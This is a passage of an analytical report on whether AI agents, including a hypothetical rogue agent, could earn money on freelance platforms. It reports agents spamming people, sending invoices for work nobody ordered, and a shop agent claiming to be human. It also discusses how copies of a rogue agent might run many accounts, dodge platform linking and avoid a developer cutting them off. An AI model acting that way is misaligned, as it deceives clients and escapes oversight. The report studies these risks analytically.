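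iLands founder Kaixin Tang apologised to Sebo and said that neither the platform nor any person had directed the emails. The company added an unsubscribe link. Tang may be right that nobody ordered the campaign, but his company had built agents that needed tokens and could send email. With tens of thousands of such agents, a flood of requests for money was predictable.

Sales seem to be rare, judging by the platform's own figures. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* counted 77,508 active agents on 23 October. It features 20 agents and gives prices for five sales, which range from $20 to $105 and total $275. Even if all the agents together had earned 100 times that total, the average would be about 35 cents each. The page lists Zack Addy as the first agent on record to earn dollars. Zack Addy had written to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the letter, so publicity may have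 helped this agent too.

Inc. Russia reports Tang's estimate that owners still buy about 80% of the tokens their agents use. Agents therefore cover at most a fifth of their running costs on average. The share could be much lower, because agents on iLands also pay one another, which brings in no outside money.

### A claim of $8,000 a month

Some public claims are much larger. A podcast said that an agent built with OpenClaw, software for running agents on one's own computer, was earning $8,000 a month. ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026) summarises Automation Labs' investigation of the claim. The summary is AI-generated, so some details may be wrong.

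According to the summary, the agent's only job was to find potential clients and send them 350 postcards, which cost about $400 in postage and $20 in inference. A human salesperson persuaded all 17 clients to sign up, and an existing marketing agency did the work. The $8,000 is about $470 per client, from which the business still had to pay the salesperson and the agency.

The agent may nonetheless have been a good investment. If all 17 clients came from the postcards, almost 5% of the people contacted became customers. That is a far better result than any agent working alone achieved, but these people were dealing with an established agency and a salesperson they could talk to.

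Judging from this example, the most useful way to check other claims is to find out who did each step of the sale, because "the agent made" can describe anything from sending a postcard to running the whole business. It also matters who paid. Grok 4.5's $5 came from its own account, and most of Pip's first income came from someone who studies AI. Costs are easy to leave out, especially a person's unpaid time.

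Operation Talon's first sale was a how-to playbook, and Running Unattended's product is a similar guide. People might buy such guides even if the method they describe has never made money except by selling the guide, so a few sales are weak evidence that the method works.

### Why the agents failed

The most common problem was a lack of customers, which the Day 30 Report and Operation Talon both attribute to the difficulty of reaching potential buyers. Operation Talon had 21 products for sale after nine days. Agents can now build products easily, but adding another one doesn't bring in visitors. A person given $300 and three days to start a business might well have earned nothing too.

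This partly explains why agents idled. An agent that has sent its emails may have nothing to do until someone replies, and sleeping saves money on inference. But Bottleneck Labs' agents left 83% of their money unspent and bought hardly any advertising, so they could have tried other things. Idle agents also did less harm than some of the busier ones.

Spam made it even harder to find customers. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's messages, and job seekers told Grok 4.5 to stop. Agents can easily send more messages, but each unwanted one makes people less willing to read the next, which lowers the win rate. Agents can also send unwanted messages when they aren't selling anything. Willison describes an unsolicited thank-you email that infuriated the programmer Rob Pike, sent by Claude Opus 4.5 as part of AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents.

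The most serious of these failures was billing for work nobody had ordered. Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5 both started sending such invoices after email limits blocked the approach they were using, though nobody had told them to cheat. Two agents are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that an agent under pressure to earn may turn to dishonest methods when honest ones fail. An operator might find out only when strangers complain, as Bottleneck Labs did.

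### Whether better models or more time would help

These results may understate what agents can earn, because the trials were short and small and used models that have since been surpassed. Three days is certainly too short, since Upwork holds payments for fixed-price jobs for longer than that. Bottleneck Labs' instruction to start "now" may also have encouraged quick methods such as mass email. But the companies that ran for 30 days did little better, and a larger budget might not have helped much either, since most agents spent little of the $300 they had.

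The point about models is stronger, because OpenAI has released several more capable models since GPT-5.6 Sol, and a few months can matter a lot, judging by the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index. The best evidence that better models also run businesses better comes from a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that the first version, run by a modified Claude, lost money. The agent sold tungsten cubes far below cost and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then upgraded the shop for a second phase. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that within six months the business was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that a year on he doubted humans could do much better.

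Petersson has an interest in saying this, but the improvement is believable. Better models and tools could plausibly prevent many of the mistakes in the other trials, including the invoices and the 40-hour sleep. The shop's success is evidence that agents have become better at serving customers. It is much weaker evidence that they can attract customers, because the shop's customers worked in the building and the agent never had to find them.

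The trials also give little evidence of how an agent would do working through a person's established account on a freelance platform, where clients are already looking for help. A rogue agent that couldn't get such an account would have to rely on methods that failed in these trials, such as its own website and unsolicited email. It would also lack the bank and payment accounts that Bottleneck Labs supplied.

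## Running many accounts at once

Even an agent that earns little could earn a lot in total if someone ran thousands of copies of it. Each copy has all the original's skills but needs its own computing power. Copying the model doesn't copy an account's reviews, verified identity or payout destination.

If a seller's account wins 20 jobs, 20 copies of an agent can do them at the same time, which is an advantage over a human freelancer. But the account still has to win those jobs, and a bad result from one copy lowers the rating that all the others depend on. An operator who wants more work than one account can win needs more accounts, which the main platforms forbid.

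### One person, one account

Upwork tells users to think of their account as lasting for life. Someone who closes an account must reopen it rather than create another, even years later. One reason Upwork gives is that a second account would let freelancers hide poor feedback. It makes a few exceptions, such as for freelancers who pay taxes in more than one country. A person can also set up an agency within their account to work as a team. However, Upwork's *Represent yourself authentically* requires each person in a larger company to have their own account and bans sharing, selling or transferring one. So an operator couldn't fill an agency with copies of an agent presented as extra freelancers.

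Fiverr may permanently suspend all the accounts of a user who runs more than one, and it forbids opening a new account to get around a suspension. According to Fiverr's *How we enforce policies*, it may also stop the user from selling, though they may finish their active orders. According to the MTurk blog, Amazon Mechanical Turk closes the duplicate and keeps the right account open when a worker has forgotten an old account and opened a new one, but it may close all of a worker's accounts if they created numerous accounts to manipulate the site.

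### How platforms link accounts

Platforms consider accounts linked when they conclude that the same party runs them. The evidence can be a shared identity, payment details, device or internet connection, or similar behaviour. Fiverr, for instance, warns users not to share their personal email, payment information or phone number, because other people could use these to create accounts in their name.

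In its transparency report for 2025, Upwork (2026) says it checks accounts when they are created and at later moments such as messaging, using both fixed rules and machine learning. When a bad actor seems to be imitating a legitimate user, Upwork can add an identity check and human review before it permanently blocks the account. In 2025 it also began detecting unauthorised bots automatically.

A single match between accounts may prove little. Families and offices share internet connections, and the cluster of related addresses that Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk was grounds for suspicion but not proof. Copies of one model would probably write alike and make the same mistakes, but so many human freelancers use the same models that similar writing would also be weak evidence. Accounts are less likely to share an identity for innocent reasons. Where a platform checks identity properly,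 the number of people willing to hold an account limits how many accounts an operator can run, however many copies of the model are available.

Figures on enforcement are scarce. Upwork reports that proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers fell by 82% in 2025 and that the number of freelancers with a verified identity rose by 22%. The fall in proposals may reflect better defences, or bad actors may have become better at hiding, since Upwork can only count those it identifies. The report has no separate count of duplicate accounts.

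Upwork also received 110,487 appeals against suspensions and granted 32,980 of them, about 30%. That rate is typical, as the European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act. Some of Upwork's reversals followed new information or a change of policy, so not all of those suspensions were mistakes. Still, the system suspends many honest users, and a platform that tried to catch more linked accounts would probably suspend even more.

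### What an account is worth

Suppose that an account earns nothing for its first *m* months, while it builds a reputation, and then earns *y* a month. Each month the platform closes it with probability *h*. The account survives the first *m* months with probability (1 − h)^m. After that it lasts 1/h months on average, counting the month in which it closes. Its expected lifetime income is therefore

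y(1 − h)^m / h

If y = $1,000 and m = 3, this is about $17,100 at a monthly closure risk of 5% and $2,560 at 20%. Quadrupling the risk cuts income by a factor of almost seven because more accounts close before they earn anything.

Two costs reduce the total. One is the cost of setting up the account and winning its first reviews, *S*. The other is any balance the platform withholds at closure, *W*, which only matters if the account has reached its earning period. The result is

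(1 − h)^m · (y/h − W) − S

The table assumes a setup cost of $300 and a withheld balance of $500, or half a month's income. That balance is plausible because Upwork holds earnings for days or weeks before releasing them. Some of the money may be delayed rather than lost, because Fiverr lets suspended freelancers withdraw their available funds after 90 days.

| Monthly closure risk | Expected income before these costs | After setup and withheld balance |
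|---|---|---|
| 5% | $17,100 | $16,400 |
| 20% | $2,560 | $2,000 |
| 50% | $250 | −$110 |

The costs hardly matter if an account lasts, but they make a short-lived account lose money. Nobody outside the platforms knows which row is realistic, because Upwork and Fiverr don't publish closure rates for accounts of this kind. The risk of closure probably also changes over an account's life.

Expected earnings from several accounts depend heavily on whether the platform can link them. At a 5% monthly risk each, ten accounts that the platform can't connect would earn an expected $171,500 before costs. If closing any one account leads the platform to close the rest, the group survives a month only if all ten escape, which has a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60%. The monthly risk for every account rises to 40%, and the formula gives only $535 per account, or $5,350 for all ten. That is less than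 a third of the expected earnings from one account alone. Even two linked accounts would together be expected to earn about $15,100, slightly less than one alone.

Real platforms miss some links between accounts, so actual results fall somewhere between these extremes. Still, the extremes show why adding accounts can reduce total income as well as raise it.

Growth also requires a steady supply of new identities. To keep 1,000 accounts earning, an operator would have to open about 58 new ones a month at a 5% closure risk and 391 at 20%. If each account earned $1,000 a month, the total would be $1 million, though so many similar sellers would tend to push prices down.

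### North Korea's remote workers

The best observed case of concealed workers earning wages on a large scale involves human programmers employed by North Korea. They work both inside the country and abroad, taking remote jobs and freelance contracts under false or stolen identities. The state keeps most of the money, and the arrangement violates UN sanctions.

The most detailed official account is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments. (The DPRK is North Korea.) It estimates that these workers brought in $350 million to $800 million in 2024. In early 2025 there were probably 1,000 to 2,000 of them abroad and 450 to 1,200 in North Korea. Those abroad earned an average of $10,000 a month, and those at home may have earned about the same.

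At $10,000 a month, 1,450 to 3,200 workers would earn between $174 million and $384 million a year, and even the higher figure barely reaches the bottom of the income estimate. The team calls its headcount conservative, and a UN panel in 2023 put the number abroad at 3,000 to 10,000, which would fit better. Either there are more workers than the team could confirm or the higher income figures are too high. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives only the top of the range, "nearly $800 million" for 2024.

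Much of the income seems to be payment for real work. The Hacker News' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme* (2025) quotes an assessment that such workers keep jobs at Fortune 500 companies and satisfy their employers. Some are freelancers. The Monitoring Team describes a group in Laos that earned over $2.5 million in five years, and the Treasury describes another there that did freelance IT work. But employers didn't know whom they were paying, and some workers stole data or demanded money after they were fired. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) notes that some may also commit financially motivated cybercrime, so the totals may include more than wages.

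North Korea has made more money from theft than from remote work. The Monitoring Team attributes at least $1.19 billion of cryptocurrency theft in 2024 to North Korean hackers. In February 2025, a single theft from the exchange Bybit brought in $1.4 billion, more than the highest estimate of what all the remote workers earned in 2024.

### Helpers and how the cases came to light

The workers depend on helpers in the countries where their employers are. Many American companies send new employees a laptop, so helpers run "laptop farms", homes where they keep these computers switched on for workers elsewhere. The security firm CrowdStrike, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), says the farms solve physical, financial and legal problems the workers can't easily solve from abroad. Workers inside North Korea rely on helpers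 even more than those posted overseas, so the Monitoring Team considers their schemes easier to disrupt.

Court cases give a rough idea of how much each concealed job earned.

| US case | Companies affected | Revenue | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty pleas, November 2025 | Over 136 | Over $2.2 million | About $16,000 |
| Sentencings, April 2026 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | About $50,000 |
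| Charges, October 2026 | Over 70 | About $3 million | About $43,000 |

The November figures come from Townhall's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $15M in Virtual Currency Stolen and Laundered* (2025), which reproduces the official announcement, and the April figures come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The averages equal about one and a half to five months of pay at $10,000 a month. Some workers held several jobs at once, so a typical job probably paid less per month and lasted longer. The figures cover only schemes that investigators found.

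CBS News' *North Korea duped U.S. companies in tech-worker scheme to fund weapons program* traces one case to a routine hire at a Houston technology firm. In the latest operation, the FBI worked with CrowdStrike to identify a network of helpers and searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas in September 2026. Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* reports that CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day that month. Payment companies also disrupted the schemes, because workers' wages were delayed or blocked when Western platforms closed their accounts.

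A helper who serves many workers makes the whole group easier to catch. The FBI seized about 187 devices in Texas, or four or five per laptop farm, though some were switches for controlling several computers. An agent quoted in ITPro's *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea* says each laptop potentially represents one company that had hired a North Korean worker. One search can therefore end several jobs, much as closing one account can lead to the closure of others linked to it.

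These schemes often took a long time to discover. The one behind the October charges allegedly ran from 2019 to about July 2025, yet it made only about $460,000 a year on average. Helpers can receive long prison sentences. The two Americans sentenced in April received nine and nearly eight years.

### Where the comparison fails

North Korea's workers are people, so they can talk to an employer and deal with a problem nobody foresaw. Their government also trains them, assigns managers to find the documents and payment accounts they need, and can absorb years of losses. Its representatives and helpers in several countries move the money. A rogue agent would start with none of this. A person running agents could recruit helpers, but would have no government to protect them from arrest.

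In other respects an agent would have an advantage over North Korea's operatives. A capable agent can be copied, unlike a good programmer. Five operatives whom the security firm Huntress uncovered were together applying for up to 60 jobs a day, and software could easily write far more applications. An agent also has no living costs and wouldn't have to hand over the 85–90% of revenue that the FBI estimates goes to the North Korean government.

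These advantages make the work cheaper and faster, but by most estimates North Korea already had thousands of capable workers, and it still needed local people to lend their names, receive equipment and handle money. Copies of an agent would need at least as much help wherever an employer or platform checks who they are. If they all used the same model rented from one company, that company could cut them all off at once.

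## The size of the market and what more supply does to prices

Clients spent $914 million through Upwork in the third quarter of 2026, 10.1% less than a year earlier. This is the platform's gross services volume, the total before it takes its fee. The number of active clients fell 10% to 717,000. At the third-quarter rate, clients would spend about $3.7 billion a year, and human and AI sellers on Upwork together can't earn more than that unless clients spend more.

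Fiverr is much smaller. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) puts Fiverr's active buyers at 2.4 million in September 2026, down from 3.3 million a year before, and their average annual spending at $373. Multiplying the two gives about $900 million a year, compared with roughly $1.1 billion the year before. Fiverr kept 28% of what buyers spent on its marketplace in the year to June (Fiverr, 2026). At that rate, all its sellers together would receive about $640 million of the $900 million.

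Both declines are getting faster. Upwork's volume had fallen only about 4% in the second quarter. Fiverr's marketplace revenue fell 15.5% in the second quarter and, according to RTTNews' *Fiverr Q3 Earnings Drop, Raises FY26 Outlook; Shares Climb* (2026), 24.7% in the third.

### Why estimates of the market differ so much

The World Bank estimated in 2023 that 154 million to 435 million people do online gig work. If they shared Upwork's annual volume equally, each would get between $8 and $24 a year. The count is high partly because it includes occasional workers, and partly because it covers many other platforms, including local ones and sites for tiny tasks such as labelling images. It counts people who want or do some work, so it indicates little about how much money there is to earn.

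Upwork cites a forecast that the wider market for digital knowledge work will reach $1.3 trillion by 2028, more than 350 times Upwork's own annual volume, but a company that wants investors has a reason to define its market broadly. An Upwork survey quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Freelancers are using AI tools more than other professionals* found that American freelancers contributed $1.27 trillion to the economy in a year, but only around half of them provided knowledge services. Much of the other freelancers' work probably can't be done remotely by software.

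Most of this money never passes through a freelance platform. Companies often give work to suppliers they already know, and an agent with no history would find that market harder to enter than Upwork. AI may be making entry harder. IT Business Net argues that employers of remote workers are going back to referrals and in-person interviews because they can no longer learn much from an application. An operator with good business contacts could sell an agent's work to these companies, but an agent working alone would depend on marketplaces where clients hire strangers.

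### One per cent of Upwork

Suppose one operator's agents won 1% of Upwork's annual volume, or about $37 million before fees. At $200 a job, the median price in the Remote Labor Index, they would have to complete about 183,000 accepted jobs a year, or 500 a day. If each account brought in $1,000 a month, the operator would need about 3,000 accounts.

The operator would keep much less than $37 million. A 10% fee would leave about $33 million. If computing cost $50 a job and clients accepted 40% of the work, as in the earlier examples, the agents would have to attempt about 457,000 jobs and spend $23 million on computing. That would leave $10 million to pay for all the proposals, including those that don't win work.

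A 1% share would be a remarkable success for one seller. But Upwork's annualised volume fell by about $410 million in the past year, 11 times what that seller would take in, so whether the whole market grows or shrinks may matter more to sellers than any one new competitor.

### Price elasticity

The effect of more supply on sellers' total earnings depends on how much more clients buy when work gets cheaper. The price elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If ε is the same at every price, clients will buy Q jobs at a price of

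P = A·Q^(−1/ε)

Here A represents how much clients want this kind of work in general. Total revenue is price times quantity:

R = A·Q^(1 − 1/ε)

The exponent is positive only if ε is greater than 1, so extra supply raises total revenue when ε is above 1 and lowers it when ε is below 1.

For example, suppose that clients buy 1,000 logos a month at $200 each, and agents then double the supply to 2,000.

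| Elasticity (ε) | New price | Total revenue, previously $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $141 | $283,000 |
| 1 | $100 | $200,000 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $100,000 |

With an elasticity of 2, the extra sales more than make up for the lower price. With an elasticity of 0.5, sellers have to cut the price by three quarters to sell the additional logos, and their combined earnings fall by half. Demand for logos could plausibly be this inelastic, since a small business rarely needs a second one however cheap it is.

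The formula describes all sellers together, but a single seller has a different incentive. If an operator supplies a share *s* of the market, one more job adds P·(1 − s/ε) to its revenue. The subtracted part is what it loses on its other jobs because the price drops slightly. With a 1% share and an elasticity of 0.5, that loss is only 2% of the price of the extra job, so the operator gains by taking the job if doing it costs less than 98% of the price. But if thousands of operators do the same, their combined revenue falls.

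Higher revenue doesn't guarantee higher profit either. When anyone can rent the same model, sellers have a reason to keep entering until the price is close to the cost of doing the work. An agent that spends $50 on computing to make a logo and sells it for $50 makes no profit. Clients would get most of the benefit, even if total spending grew.

All this assumes that A stays the same. If clients start doing the work themselves with a chatbot, A falls, and sellers get fewer jobs and probably lower prices. More supply alone would also lower prices, but clients would buy more jobs. The number of jobs therefore helps show whether a field has too many sellers or too few clients.

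### The first studies after ChatGPT

Researchers began looking for AI's effects on freelance platforms soon after ChatGPT's release. In WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), Xiang Hui explains that these markets have little friction, so a new technology should affect them sooner than others. Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou used Upwork records from before and after the release to compare freelancers in fields exposed to AI, such as writing and proofreading, with freelancers in less exposed fields.

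TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* describes a study of 92,547 freelancers. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, those in exposed fields got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less a month. The most experienced writers were hit hardest.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found a larger effect in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, which counted jobs that clients posted rather than jobs that freelancers won. According to IT Business Net, they studied nearly two million postings from 61 countries. They compared work that AI could easily automate with work that relied more on manual skills. Quartz reports that automation-prone writing and coding jobs fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Demand for writing fell most, by about 30%, and demand for image work fell by 17% after image generators appeared.

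The 2% and 21% figures conflict less than they seem to. Many postings never lead to a hire, so a fall in postings needn't cause an equal fall in jobs won. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu also followed the market for longer and selected the work most open to automation. Both studies are now of historical interest, because they measured the effects of models that are several years out of date. Siddiq and Zhang found a 7% fall in demand on Upwork in data up to March 2026, which is a better guide to the longer-term effect on freelancers who already have a track record.

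### The decline in small jobs

In its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Upwork said that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less. It had earlier called AI's replacement of freelancers real but "limited and transitional". The later statement deserves more weight because it is bad news about Upwork's own business, although management may also find it easier to blame AI than itself. At least half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index are priced at $500 or less.

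Lower search traffic is another explanation besides AI. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that changes to Google search are sending fewer visitors to Upwork, which makes it harder to attract new clients. Fiverr has the same problem, and its chief executive, Micha Kaufman, attributes it partly to AI summaries that answer a question before anyone clicks on a link. Some of these lost visitors might still have been willing to pay a freelancer if they had reached the site.

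Job postings suggest that the decline is broad. The data company Vollna, as quoted by Huxiu, analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including writing (down 32%), IT and networking (27%) and translation (20%). Vollna is separate from Upwork, but its counts include jobs that nobody wins and miss repeat work that clients arrange without a new posting.

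Jobs for beginners have fallen faster than the rest. Vollna found that postings labelled entry-level made up nearly 15% of the total in 2024 and less than 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 their number fell by 29.3%, from 106,485 to 75,268, while all postings fell by 19.1%. These jobs would be the most useful to a new agent trying to get its first reviews.

Upwork's volume fell about 4% in the second quarter, much less than the number of postings did. Clients therefore seem to be spending more on each remaining job, though ongoing contracts also add to volume without appearing as new postings. Spending per active client reached a record that quarter.

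Fiverr has a similar pattern. According to MarketBeat's *Fiverr International Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, transaction volume for projects below $1,000 fell at least 10% in most categories in the year to June, and more than 24% in writing and translation. The number of clients completing projects above $1,000 grew 13%. Programming projects above that price grew 34%, and graphics and design projects grew 25%.

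These larger projects still make up only 15% of the value of completed projects on Fiverr. If the other 85% shrank by 10%, the larger projects would have to grow by about 57% to make up the loss. Fiverr (2026) reported that transactions over $1,000 grew by 22.8% in 2025, which is fast but less than half the growth needed.

A rising average price can also be misleading. The Polish platform Useme analysed almost 125,000 contracts from the year to September 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* reports that the number of copywriting contracts fell by 12%, while their median value rose by more than 22%. Useme's chief executive says copywriters are moving from small tasks to larger projects. But the median would also rise if the cheapest jobs disappeared, even if no copywriter earned more for the same work.

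### Larger projects that involve AI

The best evidence for new demand comes from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a report that OpenAI and Upwork released in November. It compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork, and examines how clients combine tasks into projects. In AI-related postings, clients increasingly ask for work such as connecting AI to a company's existing applications or producing AI-generated video. Such a project may require someone to build, connect and test a whole system.

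According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same subcategory and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts that led to recorded work, freelancers worked about 41% more hours on the AI-related ones in the first 90 days. These figures come from different groups of contracts, but together they suggest that AI-related projects have larger budgets mainly because they involve more work.

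Upwork's *Future Workforce Index* (2026) reports that freelancers doing AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't use AI. Much of this difference is probably because AI work is concentrated in fields that already pay well, such as software, so adding AI to a job in a poorly paid field is unlikely to raise a freelancer's pay by 34%.

The data run to April 2026, and the comparison shows an association but does not establish that AI caused it. Clients with complicated projects may be more likely to mention AI, and would have had larger budgets anyway. Both companies also have an interest in the result. OpenAI sells the models these clients want to use, and Upwork has to convince investors that larger projects will replace the small ones it is losing.

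A larger budget is useful to an agent only if the agent can do the extra work. Winning one long contract saves it from having to win several short ones, which helps a seller that wins few of its bids. But a client who pays for a complete system may refuse all of it because one connection doesn't work, and the agent would waste more computing than on a small job.

### A shrinking pool or new demand

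One view is that agents would compete for a limited amount of money that is already shrinking. The opposing view is that cheaper work lets clients buy things they couldn't afford before, so total spending could grow even as the price of each job falls. Each view can be true of some kinds of work.

Video is the most convincing example of growth. Rzeczpospolita reports that the number of video contracts on Useme rose by more than two thirds in a year, making video the platform's largest category. On Fiverr, demand for AI video advertisements rose by 63%, and demand for those that imitate customers' own videos rose by 265%. A small shop that could never afford a film crew may well buy a cheap advertisement, and another the next month.

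Contract starts in generative AI and creative production on Upwork also rose quickly, by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Together, these changes suggest that total earnings rose by about 65%. If more supply caused the whole change, the elasticity would be about 4.6. The true elasticity is probably much lower, because clients' growing interest in this kind of work also increased the number of jobs at any given price.

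Other AI work is doing less well. Huxiu reports that earnings from more basic AI tasks on Upwork fell by 28%. Upwork says that the volume of professional services in which experts use AI grew by 72%, "with earnings rising 22%", but doesn't say whether that means earnings per job or total earnings. If it means total earnings, and volume means the number of jobs, average pay per job fell by about 29%. This ambiguity greatly weakens one of the main pieces of evidence that skilled work with AI is becoming more valuable.

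New kinds of work also attract new sellers. Freelancer.com found in 2025 that generative-AI projects received 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones, according to Huxiu. If each project leads to one hire, the average bid on a generative-AI project is 53% as likely to win as one on an ordinary project. Upwork has said it has about 80,000 AI specialists, and AI-related work on the platform brings in about $330 million a year. Divided equally, that would be about $4,100 a year per specialist.

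Some of the new demand is for repairing AI output. La Nación's *Nueva paradoja de la IA* reports that Freelancer.com postings mentioning AI errors or corrections rose by 87% to 10,760 between August 2025 and June 2026. A Spanish designer quoted in the article earned 60% to 70% of her 2025 income from such work, but the pay was low and she sometimes had to redo the designs from scratch. Agents have a poor chance of winning these jobs, since the client has usually tried AI already and wants a person to fix the result. These postings are also few compared with the 2.2 million that Vollna counted on Upwork.

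So far, growth in AI-related work has been much too small to offset the losses in other work. Huxiu reports that spending on AI-related work at Upwork grew by over 40% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Growth at that rate to $330 million implies an increase of about $95 million. Over a similar period, Upwork's total annualised volume fell by about $410 million, so spending on everything else must have fallen by around $505 million. The growth in AI-related work offset about a fifth of that fall. If other spending fell by the same percentage again, AI-related work would have to grow by about 130% in a year to keep the total steady.

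These figures cover slightly different periods and only one platform. Some clients who left Upwork may be spending the money on freelancers they found elsewhere or on AI tools, so the totals can't show whether worldwide spending on this kind of work is rising or falling. But they do show that a seller who depends on Upwork is competing for less money than a year ago.

Clients in the growing parts of the market also tend to want more experience. Vollna found that about 4% of postings in the Upwork category that includes AI technology were for beginners, while almost 47% were for experts. Huxiu describes a $2,000 video project whose client wanted to see previous advertisements and evidence of how well they had sold. An agent might be able to make the video, but without earlier clients it would have no sales figures to show. Clients are cutting their spending fastest on small jobs with simple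 instructions, which are the jobs such an agent could most easily win.

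## Competition from the companies that make the models

Many clients who no longer hire freelancers for small jobs can get the work directly from a model. The model's developer therefore competes with any agent that sells the same work. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can buy, a client has no reason to pay it more than the developer's price plus the value of the effort it saves them. That effort shrinks as clients learn to use the models. A rogue agent would probably be in a worse position, because it would have to run an older or weaker model on rented hardware.

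### One job at current prices

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million input tokens cost $8 and a million output tokens cost $40, which is 20% less than Fable 5.1 charged for each. These prices are for the API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. Repeated input, such as the history that an agent resends at every step, costs $0.20 per million tokens.

The median price of a freelance job in the Remote Labor Index is $200. If an agent doing such a job used 2 million tokens of new input ($16), 50 million of repeated input ($10) and 600,000 of output ($24), the tokens would cost $50 in total. The token counts are assumptions, but the total is plausible given the spending caps that the Center for AI Safety set in July.

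Small tasks are much cheaper. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) spent $75 on 63 runs of Fable 5.1 on programming tasks, and 58 runs succeeded, or $1.29 per success. The analyst firm Signal65 calculated a cost of $2.46 per correct task for the same model on a set of workplace jobs.

A client who already has a subscription may pay nothing extra. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its Pro and Max plans, which cost $20 and $200 a month in July, according to Financial Express' *Claude Fable 5’s access to be limited from today* (2026). A long job could use up a Pro subscriber's allowance before it is finished, but a month of Max costs the same as this one freelance job.

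To see what the client would pay an agent, assume that the model produces acceptable work 40% of the time, whoever runs it. A client who runs it pays the developer's price, *c*, even if the result is useless, and also spends time on instructions and setup. Call the value of that time *T*. A client who hires the agent pays *P*, but only if the work is acceptable. If *a* is the share of acceptable work, hiring the agent costs *a·P* on average, so the highest price the client would pay is

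P = (c + T) / a

At that price, the agent's average margin on each job it wins is

(1 − f)·(c + T) − C

where *f* is the platform's fee and *C* is the agent's own computing cost. The table assumes a 10% fee and $50 of computing for both sides.

| Value of the trouble saved | Highest price | Agent's average margin |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $200 | $22 |
| $20 | $175 | $13 |
| $10 | $150 | $4 |
| $0 | $125 | −$5 |

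The agent can therefore charge the full $200 only while the client would pay at least $30 to avoid running the model themselves. Many professionals earn more than that in an hour. Once the client finds running the model easy, the agent loses money, because it pays a platform fee that the developer doesn't. The margins exclude the cost of finding work. At $1.45 per proposal, an agent with a $13 margin has to win 11% of its proposals to break even, and one with a $4 margin has to win 36%.

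Expensive projects leave more room for profit at first. If a $600 project also needed only $50 of computing, clients who hired the agent would pay $190 more on average than those who ran the model themselves. But that gap gives clients a much stronger reason to learn to use the model, and other sellers a reason to offer a lower price.

### Cheaper models

The price of a given level of capability is falling quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports Anthropic's claims that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. The newer models are also better, so the cost of matching the old ones probably fell further. Competition also pushes prices down. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed similarly to Fable 5 at a third of the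 cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

Cheaper computing adds little to an agent's profit, because the client can buy it too. If the cost of the job above halved to $25 and the trouble saved stayed at $20, the highest price would drop from $175 to $112.50, and the agent's margin would rise only from $13 to $15.50.

Developers could cut prices further. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers. If the $50 job were typical, it would cost Anthropic about $7.50 to run. The company needs much of the difference to pay for research, but it could still undercut an agent that pays list price.

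### An agent without the newest model

A developer can cut off a customer's account, so a rogue agent would probably avoid depending on such an account. It could instead use a stolen copy of a model or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In May, Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer, longer estimates for particular skills, including about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning in September and six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October.

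At the current rate of progress, a few months make a large difference to how much freelance work models can do. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a figure Anthropic now also publishes. Four months earlier, the best score was 15.8%. If open-weight models lag by four months on this work too, the best of them would succeed on about 16% of projects. If they lag by seven months and scores double every three months, the best would succeed on about 8%. These are rough estimates, because the list Scale Labs published in July includes no open-weight models.

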